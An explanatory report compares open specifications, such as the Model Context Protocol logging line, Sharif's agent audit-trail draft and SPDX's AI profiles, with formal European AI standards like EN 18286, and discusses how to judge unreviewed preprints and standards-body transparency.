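# Open Specifications as a Route to AI Safety Standards, and How to Weigh Unreviewed Preprints

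## What a specification, a standard and a preprint are

A specification is a document stating what a system, process or record must do or contain, precisely enough for different people to implement it alike. For example, two factories that have never been in contact can make a USB plug and socket that fit together because both follow the same drawings. AI safety needs the same kind of agreement on matters such as which tests a developer runs before releasing a model, or what record an AI system keeps of its own actions. Many of these rules now begin as public drafts that anyone may read and criticise. Formal standards bodies such as ISO, IEC, IEEE, CEN and CENELEC, which adopt standards through fixed stages and votes, work on the same subjects more slowly, but their standards carry more legal weight. Companies and researchers also publish their own safety policies and papers, often before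 any outside expert has checked them.

### One logging rule, written twice

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, with little or no human approval for each one. If it pays the wrong invoice, somebody will want to know what it did and when, which is why there are rules about logs.

One such rule appears in the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), has one line on the subject for clients, the applications that call outside tools on a model's behalf: they SHOULD "Log tool usage for audit purposes". Under this line, an auditor could not fault a developer who writes only "tool used" in a file, with no date, and deletes the file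 days later. Nor could the auditor fault one who keeps every detail of every call for ten years, including customers' medical records.

A testable version might run:

> Before sending a tool call, the client MUST write one record of it to the log. The record MUST contain the agent's identifier, the tool's name, the time in UTC to the millisecond, and the SHA-256 hash of the call's parameters, serialised as in RFC 8785. If the client cannot write the record, it MUST NOT send the call.

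A SHA-256 hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint. Anyone can now test a client by making a hundred calls and counting the records, then filling the disk to see whether call 101 goes out. The clause about RFC 8785 matters because it fixes one order and spacing for the data. Without it, two clients that list the same parameters in a different order would get different fingerprints for the same call.

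The capitalised words mark normative statements, the sentences that impose a requirement or recommendation. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, set out their usual meanings, and the protocol's previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopts them explicitly. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks something truly optional. SHOULD lets implementers do otherwise for valid reasons, provided they have understood and weighed the consequences. A client that logs nothing can therefore still conform to the protocol if its developers meet those conditions.

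A rule can be strongly worded and still be imprecise, though. Under the same protocol, servers, the programs that offer the tools, MUST "Implement proper access controls", but no tester could settle what "proper" means. By contrast, a program can instantly check the earlier rule that if a server declares a format for its results, the results MUST fit that format.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, attempts a much fuller logging rule. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, posted the draft in March 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the Internet's technical standards. Every record needs eleven fields, among them a unique identifier, a timestamp, the type of action and its outcome. One field links the records into a chain:

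prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is the RFC 8785 serialisation, and "hex" means the result is written as 64 characters. So record 6 contains the fingerprint of record 5. If someone later edits record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 6, and the verifier MUST flag the log as tampered. This catches a careless edit, but someone who controls the whole log can edit record 5 and recompute every later fingerprint, and the check will pass. Digital signatures make that harder, but the draft leaves them optional.

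The March draft was precise, but it had a gap. A developer could write every record after the action had finished and still conform fully, so the log would give no evidence that any check had been in place to stop a bad payment. Sharif closed this gap in a revision of August 2026, crediting feedback from independent implementers. Records now need a twelfth field stating whether the client wrote them before, during or after the action, and a record of a refused decision MUST come before the action. The log alone is not enough to verify that the client fills in this field truthfully.

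### Open specifications and formal standards

An open specification is one that anyone may read, implement and propose changes to, usually through a public repository and under an open licence. A working group drafts all or part of it and agrees on the text. A maintainer has authority to accept or reject changes. Community review is criticism of the public draft by anyone who chooses to take part, through comments, meetings or proposed edits. Some projects also supply a reference implementation, which is working software that shows the specification can be implemented, and conformance tests, which check whether an implementation does what the specification requires.

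SPDX, for example, is a format for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. In 2021 a working group began extending it to datasets and AI models. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports 82 meetings and 92 participants by May 2024, though only 20 people came to more than six meetings. Reviewers proposed 20 edits to the AI parts of the draft through the public repository, and the group accepted 16. The draft received real scrutiny, but mostly from a couple of dozen people.

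A formal standard is a document that a formal standards body has adopted. A specification can also be a formal standard. SPDX, for example, was developed at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. That standard does not cover the AI fields, which SPDX 3.0 introduced in April 2024.

Logging also has a formal counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), which was open for comment and a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached final draft and that a related European draft, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, so neither was finished.

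A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Adoption by a standards body is not enough to create this presumption. NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), the Irish edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, costs 82 euros before tax, and NSAI advises buyers to check whether the Official Journal cites a standard.

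### Public, reviewed, binding

People confuse three questions about a specification, standard or preprint: whether anyone can read it, whether anyone competent has checked it and for what, and whether anyone has to follow it. You can infer almost nothing about the other two from a yes to one.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is public and binding. It requires high-risk AI systems, a category the Act defines, to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The rule applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Legislators debated and passed it, but that is different from engineers checking that the logs would be useful. For most systems, the article is almost as loose as the protocol's one line, because it states the purposes logs must serve but not what they must contain. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric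 identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

SPDX's AI fields are public and have been through community review, but nobody has to use them unless a customer writes them into a contract, which then binds the supplier. The MUSTs in a voluntary specification apply only to people who want to claim conformance. Bradner similarly notes that the force of key words such as MUST depends on the level of the document that contains them.

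National standards bodies have commented and voted on the formal logging draft, unlike an unchecked web page, but ordinary readers have to pay for it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German body's edition of the draft, runs to 56 pages and costs from 105.20 euros. A paper can pass expert review without being binding. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of system events fall short in high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. A regulator may find that persuasive, but no company has to act on it.

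Company policies are harder to classify. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations, including incident response and security controls. Those obligations may well bind the company, but the framework is OpenAI's own account of how it meets them.

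| Document | Free to read? | Who has checked it? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | EU legislators | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SPDX AI and Dataset profiles | Yes | An open working group and public commenters | Nobody, unless a contract or law calls for them |
| ISO/IEC draft 24970 | DIN sells its edition | National standards bodies | Nobody yet |
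| *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper | Yes | Conference reviewers | Nobody |
| Sharif's logging draft | Yes | Some implementers | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | OpenAI | OpenAI, as far as the law or its own promises reach |

Sharif's draft also shows that publicity alone guarantees little. In both versions, Sharif writes that Article 12(2) obliges logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but that paragraph only lists the purposes of logging. The August revision also still gives August 2026 as the start date. Anyone could have caught the first mistake by checking the law, but either nobody did or nobody told Sharif. The implementers who sent feedback were presumably looking at the record format.

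### What a preprint server checks

A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference chooses experts to assess a paper before deciding whether to accept it.

Computer scientists mostly post their preprints on arXiv, a free server. Its moderators check whether a submission has the form of a scholarly paper, belongs in the subject category its authors picked and breaks no obvious rules, for instance by copying someone else's text. They do not check the proofs or whether the conclusions follow from the data. Peer reviewers are supposed to check both, and an editor can withhold acceptance until the authors fix the problems the reviewers find. Moderation typically takes days, while peer review takes months.

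Other readers may check a preprint after it is posted. In 2023 a preprint announced a room-temperature superconductor, and within a couple of weeks replication attempts and further preprints seemed to have debunked it. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, which retells the episode, adds that such attention is rare and that the vast majority of preprints probably get no meaningful vetting. That estimate isn't based on a count, but it is plausible, since a proposed incident-reporting template attracts much less attention than a claimed superconductor.

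The label "preprint" describes a stage of publication, and it can be out of date. The server copy of Rajbahadur and colleagues' paper on SPDX has the header of a 2026 software engineering conference and a row of placeholder letters where the publisher's identifier belongs. It may therefore be an accepted paper that the publisher had not yet finalised. The header doesn't prove this, because authors fill in the template themselves, but the conference programme would show whether the paper was accepted. The paper also gives a total of 36 new fields, although its counts for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. Perhaps two fields appear in both.

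### Why safety frameworks appear where they do

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should identify, test and limit the risks of AI systems. Few are published in journals, mostly for mundane reasons.

A framework is a proposal or a set of commitments, so it has no experiment for a reviewer to check, and few journals publish such work. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* similarly argues that AI ethics is a young field with few high-ranking specialist outlets, and that this is a good reason to preprint. Review can also take too long. The Model Context Protocol went through a major revision between November 2025 and July 2026, so a framework about agents that spent those months in review could describe software that people had stopped using when it came out.

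The choice among the remaining places depends on what the author wants. A preprint gives a researcher a dated copy that others can cite, and early feedback if anyone is interested. A repository suits a group that wants proposed edits, and it keeps a history of who changed what. On its own website, a company can publish a document as soon as its lawyers approve and revise it at any time, but outsiders may not see what changed unless the company keeps old versions up. Some of these documents are written mainly for regulators, as OpenAI's description of its Frontier Governance Framework suggests, and regulators don't need them to appear in a journal.

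In all of these places, the author's name is the reader's main clue to quality. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* gives this as a reason to doubt that preprints put unknown researchers on equal terms with famous ones. Preprints can also be very influential. The article's example is a 2023 paper by researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, that found "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,183 citations by January 2024.

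### The word "standard" in a title

Anyone can call a document a standard, so the word proves nothing in a title. Sharif subtitles a one-author draft "A Standard Logging Format", and Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, gives the name Agentic Integrity Verification Standard to an individual submission from the company SwarmSync.AI. Sharif's front page also has the line "Intended status: Standards Track", which records what the author hopes for. The IETF's listing of the March version shows no intended status, and the notice on the draft allows it to be cited only as "work in progress". Even the ISO/IEC logging draft, which has an international vote behind it, may not be called an International Standard before publication, according to the notice on its cover. Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995), in *Not All RFCs are Standards*, complained that readers took publication in the RFC series as a form of recognition,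 although the series includes experiments and informational notes as well as the IETF's standards. They had seen very little evidence of vendors exploiting this on purpose, but they worried that a client might buy a product believing that it followed an Internet standard when the document behind it was only informational. They pointed out that each RFC gives its status on the first page, and that people who quote it sometimes leave that part out.

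## Choosing between an open project and a formal standards body

In an open project, a maintainer can accept a change one day and release it the next. A formal standards body takes a document through authorisation, drafting, public enquiry, a ballot and publication, and can skip a stage only where its rules or boards allow. Whether a draft can be called a standard depends on how far it has got through these stages.

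### How a formal standard gets made

Authorisation means the body's members agree to start the work and give it to a technical committee, a standing group of experts on one subject. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission must also make a request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and NSAI in Ireland, then appoint experts to write the text in working groups.

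Once the experts have a full draft, the standards body opens a public enquiry. Anyone may comment through a national body, and the national bodies also vote on the draft. An enquiry usually takes about three months, as it did for the international logging draft. The experts then revise the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies cast a final yes or no vote. CEN and CENELEC call this the formal vote, and it takes about two months. If the text passes, the standards body publishes it and the national bodies sell it.

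The enquiry and the vote together take about five months, but a European standard takes about six years on average, according to a Commission estimate reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Most of that time must therefore go on writing, arguing and waiting. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform meant to cut the average to four years.

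### EN 18286, date by date

The first European standard written for the AI Act took less time than average to develop. EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. (EN marks a finished European standard and prEN a draft.) It came from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to work on AI.

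According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a bill. The Commission confirmed the year in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent a revised request in 2025, after the Act had become law.

The enquiry's start date, 30 October 2025, comes from Longterm Wiki, a weak source. But it fits CEN-CENELEC's notice, after a mid-October meeting, that the enquiry would open in the coming weeks.

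CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June 2026 as the approval date of EN 18286, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July. June looks right for the vote, because Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) already reported the result on 10 July. The 12 July date probably marks a later formality. CEN-CENELEC announced publication that summer in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

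The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October, so the announcement seems to have come a few days after the standard took legal effect.

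The process took about 41 months from request to citation. About 29 months passed before the enquiry opened. The enquiry, the handling of comments and the vote took about eight more, and publication and the Commission's final check took four.

### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 several of the other AI drafts were badly late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and agreed on exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. After a positive enquiry, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

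Both changes take influence away from committee members, who would understandably object. An expert who had argued over a clause for two years might find that the small group had rewritten it with one round of comments left. Someone who spotted an error during the enquiry might see it go into the published standard anyway. If the Commission then cited that standard, companies could use it, error included, to show that they met the law.

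CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the small group would only consolidate the drafts. It said the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders, and that it had consulted the "Annex III organisations", four groups with a recognised role under EU standardisation law that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment.

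This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, since somebody has to turn proposals into a text, but a poor reason to skip the vote. An open enquiry is much less useful if nobody has to act on the comments before publication.

The vote on EN 18286 did take place, however. Danish Standards, a voting member of CEN, wrote in July 2026 that the member states had approved the standard "in the formal vote". The working group therefore had a chance to deal with comments from the enquiry before the text became final. The shortcut could still apply to the other drafts.

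The vote was not the main cause of delay, since skipping it would have saved perhaps two months out of 41. The small drafting group addressed the part that was slow.

### What the citation gives a company

A company that sells software for sorting job applications will need a quality management system under Article 17 of the AI Act, because the Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. The company could design its own system and be ready to explain to a regulator how it meets each requirement of the article. It could instead follow EN 18286, which since October 2026 has given companies that follow it a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The regulator can still challenge that presumption.

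The presumption is narrow. EN 18286 touches on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC, but it doesn't settle those subjects. They have their own articles in the Act, and the Commission asked for separate standards on them. The Commission says its 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. The omission of Article 9, on risk management, is probably a mistake, since JTC 21 is drafting a risk management standard and the request itself refers to Articles 9 to 15.

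The presumption of conformity begins only when a standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union, so a company that bought EN 18286 the day it was published and followed it in full would still have had to wait until October to benefit from it.

Following a different formal standard on the same subject does not help either. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, could serve for Article 17, and concluded that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may fall on the organisation's own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore use an excellent 42001 system to protect its revenue and reputation while giving little thought to the applicants its software rejects.

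The Commission also checks the drafts, and in February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all of them. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, overlaps between standards, and the standards' structure and scope. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The Model Context Protocol's requirement for "proper access controls" would meet neither criterion. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

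### The postponement and the remaining drafts

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliament and Council (2026) approved a postponement on 16 and 29 June, which took effect on 27 July. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as causes.

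Companies shouldn't expect the same thing to happen again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of standards. The obligations therefore start on those dates even if the standards are late.

On 10 July 2026 Danish Standards listed four drafts out for enquiry: taxonomy (prEN 18288), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), risk management (prEN 18228) and logging (prEN 18229-1). The last enquiry was due to close on 20 August. The computer vision draft (prEN 18281) had been through its enquiry and was heading for another vote. The drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284) were with the Commission, and their enquiries were expected in September.

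EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. If the bias and data drafts began their enquiries in September 2026 and kept the same pace, they would be cited around the end of August 2027, leaving providers about three months to put them into practice. Skipping the formal vote would add a little time, and a failed vote or a critical review by the Commission would use it up.

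Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a fallback. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

### Are open projects faster?

The best available comparison shows little difference in speed between an open project and a formal standards body, though people often choose an open project because they expect it to be quicker. SPDX's AI group took about three years to release its fields, and EN 18286 took about three years and two months from request to publication.

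Two cases can't settle the matter, and these two are not alike. SPDX's group defined a few dozen fields, while JTC 21 had to write rules for a whole organisation, in support of a law whose final text did not exist when the work began. EN 18286 was also the first of its family to finish, and comparing SPDX with the bias draft instead puts the open project well ahead. Still, SPDX's three years suggest that getting several dozen people to agree on a text is slow wherever they do it.

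Open projects are clearly faster at revising specifications. Sharif revised the agent logging draft within five months of posting it, which is barely enough time for a standards body to finish an enquiry and a vote.

Open projects also let developers implement a draft on the day it appears and report what breaks. JTC 21's projects are confidential while they are under way, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so most engineers first see the text at the enquiry. The enquiry for EN 18286 came 29 months after the request. This difference matters most for subjects such as AI agents, where the software changes faster than either kind of group can finish a document.

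### The complaint about secrecy and company dominance

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, published an investigation of JTC 21 in January 2025. *Bias baked in* drew on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people in European AI standard-setting. It argued that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google were pushing for light standards that could hollow out the AI Act, and that independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and short of money.

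Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the European Commission why a process that produces part of EU law had no public minutes or lists of participants. In the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials answered that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and appears in the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. The code is an odd document to cite because, as the Commission later explained to the Ombudsman, it forbids participants to reveal who else was in the room, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes.

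Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It could only complain about the Commission, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and the Ombudsman's powers cover EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September (Anjinho 2025).

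Much of the dispute was about when a standard becomes law. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it held that the Commission had to disclose harmonised standards on request because of the public interest in free access to the law. The campaigners concluded that the drafting should be open too. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

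The Commission is probably right about what the Court decided, but that doesn't mean the minutes should stay closed. The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president in April 2026 that the Court took no position on whether there may also be an overriding public interest in minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Parliaments also publish their debates on bills that are not yet law.

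The Commission also said that it did not hold the documents. In August 2025 it had told the campaigners that the department in charge "does not receive agendas and minutes directly". Yet seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and five people in the unit that supervises the AI Act could log in to the committee's folders. The Commission may well be correct that being able to open a file is different from holding it, but that distinction doesn't help a member of the public who wants to read the minutes.

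The evidence on company dominance is thin on both sides. The Commission has no official figures, but it pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission gave no response rate, and "independents" may include consultants paid by companies, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A head count also doesn't show who writes the text or who has time to attend every meeting.

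Some facts count against the charge. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this. They average 1.65 million euros a year for Small Business Standards, 1.37 million for ANEC, 833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and 366,000 for ETUC, and they cover all of these groups' standards work, not only AI. Open projects seldom have anything similar. Anyone could take part in SPDX, but the published account doesn't show that anyone was paid specifically to speak for consumers.

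The campaigners also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would shut out AI developers, who know the most about the technology. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but not against disclosing who has them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

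The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She also suggested ways to make the bodies more open. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

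The campaigners therefore lost their claim that the Commission had failed in its duties, but won some support for a more open process. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they came too late for EN 18286, which had gone through enquiry, vote, publication and citation while the case was running.

### Cost, stability and liability

| | Open project | Formal body, European route |
|---|---|---|
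| Time to a first agreed version | About three years for SPDX's AI fields | About three years for EN 18286, six on average |
| Cost of reading it | Free | Usually a fee, though the Commission must disclose cited standards on request |
| Minutes | Often public | Closed to outsiders |
| Who takes part | Anyone with the time | Experts whom national bodies appoint, and some publicly funded interest groups |
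| Stability | Can change within months | Fixed until the next edition or amendment |
| Legal effect | None, unless a contract or law refers to it | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
| Liability | Stays with the user | Stays with the user, who has the presumption as a defence before regulators |

The price of a formal standard is a nuisance for a company but an obstacle for a student, a charity or a volunteer developer. Anyone who needs standards on risk, data, logging and security will have to buy each one. Since the 2024 ruling, a person can ask the Commission for a cited standard instead. The Commission's reform proposal would codify this right and create registers to make cited standards easier to find. None of this helps with drafts or with standards that no EU law relies on.

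A fixed text is useful in contracts. If a hospital requires its supplier to follow EN 18286:2026, both sides know which words apply. A contract that requires "the current version" of an open specification may impose different requirements by the time the software arrives. For example, when Sharif added the twelfth field, a log that had satisfied the March draft no longer satisfied the August one. Naming a dated version avoids this, provided the project keeps its old versions available. Formal standards have the opposite problem, since a mistake can stay in force for years.

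Following a formal standard protects a company from liability less than people expect. In the case behind the 2016 ruling, a Dublin builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had swollen and cracked a youth centre. The Court held that the presumption of conformity did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under ordinary contract law. By the same reasoning, a company could follow EN 18286 in full, satisfy its regulator and still lose a customer's lawsuit over faulty software.

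Open specifications offer less legal protection than formal standards. Their licences usually disclaim all warranties, so a developer who follows one and causes harm can't pass the liability to the working group, though formal standards bodies don't accept that liability either. Following a respected open specification may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the company has to persuade the court that the specification was worth relying on.

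### Which route suits which purpose

A company that wants a presumption of conformity under the AI Act has to use a formal standard, because only one that the Commission requested and then cited provides it. Anyone who wants to shape that standard has to work through a national standards body or one of the funded interest groups. Joining during the drafting is best, because most of the structure is in place by the enquiry, and under the October 2025 rules comments made then might be deferred to the next edition.

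An open project is the better choice for data formats, interfaces and test methods that different programs have to share, because implementers find mistakes and the group can fix them within weeks. It also suits subjects that are still changing, such as what an AI agent should record before it makes a payment. A researcher or small charity with no travel budget will also usually make more progress in an open project, provided a few people keep taking part.

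Buyers and public authorities can use either an open specification or a formal standard. For a purchase next month, a dated open specification with working software is more useful than a formal draft that may be approved next year. For a ten-year contract, or one that a court may have to interpret, a formal standard is the safer reference.

Groups that want fast revision first and legal weight later can start in the open and take a settled text to a formal body, as SPDX did with its core format. The reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 would make this easier by widening the use of outside technical specifications and letting companies rely on some intermediate results before a standard is finished. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. Until they do, a group that needs legal effect by December 2027 should already be in the committee.

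## Drafting an open specification and collecting comments

A group that drafts in the open has no ballot timetable, so it has to set its own stages. From 2021 to April 2024, the SPDX working group wrote its AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an AI system's models and data. It followed an order that would suit most projects: define the problem, form a working group, list candidate requirements, set rules for including them, publish drafts, answer comments and release. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from Rajbahadur and colleagues, who took part and are therefore judging their own work.

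### The problem and the people

An ordinary software bill of materials can show that a hospital's scheduling program contains version 2.1 of some library, but it has no proper place to record which data the supplier used to train a model. The SPDX group set out to learn whether the existing format held enough information for regulatory compliance, licensing, auditing and transparency in AI systems. Naming these uses lets the group ask which one a proposed new field would serve.

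The group met online for an hour a week. Anyone could come, but until mid-2022 most people came because a member had invited them or a colleague had mentioned the meetings. By the time the group opened a public mailing list on 7 June 2022, its members had already drawn up most of the first list of fields. A project that wants outsiders to influence its list should recruit them before writing it.

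The participants included researchers, professors, product managers, software developers, chief technology officers and licensing lawyers. Rajbahadur and colleagues mention no auditors or regulators, although compliance and auditing were among the stated purposes. An auditor or regulator could have said early on which fields they would read.

The group kept an open agenda, decided by consensus, and used the mailing list and a public repository between meetings. From April 2022 it recorded every meeting and archived the recordings publicly. The SPDX AI Working Group still meets weekly, and anyone can add a topic by editing the agenda.

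### Choosing the fields

In early 2022 the members listed everything they thought an AI bill of materials might record. Starting in July, they compared their list with documents that developers already wrote: model cards (which describe a trained model), datasheets (which describe a dataset), and AI factsheets. In all, they considered 103 candidate fields.

The group then needed a rule for rejecting fields. A field could go in only if it was relevant to the purposes of the AI bill of materials, there was some way to represent it, and the group agreed that it was necessary.

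How easily information could be represented strongly influenced what the group included. Before the release, practitioners told the researchers they wanted fields on how a company configures and deploys its system, but the group put those off to a later version because the information was hard to capture. For safety risk, it adopted an existing scale, the EU's method for assessing the general safety of products, instead of inventing one. SPDX warns in the specification that this scale differs from the risk categories in the AI Act, so a buyer can't use the entry to tell whether the Act treats a system as high-risk.

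To decide whether a specification needs a field, it is more useful to ask who would read the entry and what they would do differently because of it than to ask whether everyone agrees the field is necessary. If half the members want a field on child safety and half don't, asking whether everyone agrees doesn't help them decide.

### Counting the fields

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that the group cut the 103 candidates to 36 fields, but their figures for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. Two shared fields would explain the difference, but the specification shows three.

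SPDX divides its specification into profiles, each a set of fields for one purpose. The AI and Dataset profiles define new fields, and they also take some general fields that SPDX already had for software and make them compulsory. In version 3.0.1, from December 2024, SPDX (2024) lists both kinds:

| | AI profile | Dataset profile | Different fields in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fields | 15 | 13 | 28 |
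| General fields made compulsory | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 35 |

Both profiles require the release time, download location and primary purpose. The AI profile also requires the supplier and version number, and the Dataset profile also requires the build time and originator. So the total is 35, excluding five subfields that break down energy use. Rajbahadur and colleagues may have miscounted the overlap or used figures from an earlier draft. The one-field difference hardly matters, but they also call all 36 fields new, and only 28 are.

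This was hard to work out in April 2024, because the tables in version 3.0 (SPDX, 2024) listed only the 15 and 13 new fields. An earlier draft of the AI profile, reproduced in ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, had also shown the five compulsory general fields. A developer working only from the April tables could therefore have left out the supplier's name without knowing it was compulsory. The December edition shows the compulsory fields again, along with every field the profiles inherit.

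### A small compulsory core

None of the 15 new AI fields is compulsory, and the only compulsory one among the 13 new dataset fields is the type of data, such as images or text. A company can therefore publish a valid record of an AI model that gives its name, supplier, version, release date, download location, purpose and licences but omits its training data, known limitations and safety risk.

The group chose this on purpose. Its early drafts tried to capture every detail, but practitioners kept objecting that their organisations did not hold such records. Some of the information does not exist at all. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image datasets long used to train models, do not fully disclose their sources, so even a willing company could not fill in the entry. Size was another problem, since a complete record for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes.

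The group therefore kept the compulsory part small and simplified many of the optional fields. For example, it created one field for already documented biases instead of trying to list every possible form of bias.

Rajbahadur and colleagues also point to model cards, which ask for many fields. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, over 60% of models and 70% of datasets lack a complete card. The researchers take this as a sign that long forms put people off. That is plausible, but much of the work on Hugging Face is hobby work that nobody would document under any rule, so the figures don't show how much the length matters.

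The group was probably right that a demanding first version would have gone unused. But the optional fields include the ones a company has most reason to leave blank. If the field for limitations is empty, a buyer can't tell whether the developer looked and found none, never looked, or preferred not to say. SPDX could have made a few of these fields compulsory and accepted "not assessed" as an answer. It already accepts a similar entry, "noAssertion", in the field for how autonomous a system is. Some companies would write "not assessed" in every field, but buyers could at least see that they had done so.

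### Publishing drafts and answering comments

From 2022, members took early drafts to the Open Source Summit, a Linux Foundation conference held in several regions, and to other groups working on related subjects. On 8 May 2023, SPDX published the first of two release candidates, which are near-final drafts that people can try building software on. It invited makers of bill-of-materials tools to propose edits in the public repository.

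The consultation lasted just over eleven months. The group discussed the 20 proposed edits in its meetings, but Rajbahadur and colleagues don't explain why it refused four of them. A project that expects disagreement should write a short reason beside each refusal, because otherwise the next person with the same idea will propose it again.

The changes that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe as significant came from conversations, mostly with people who might never have opened the repository.

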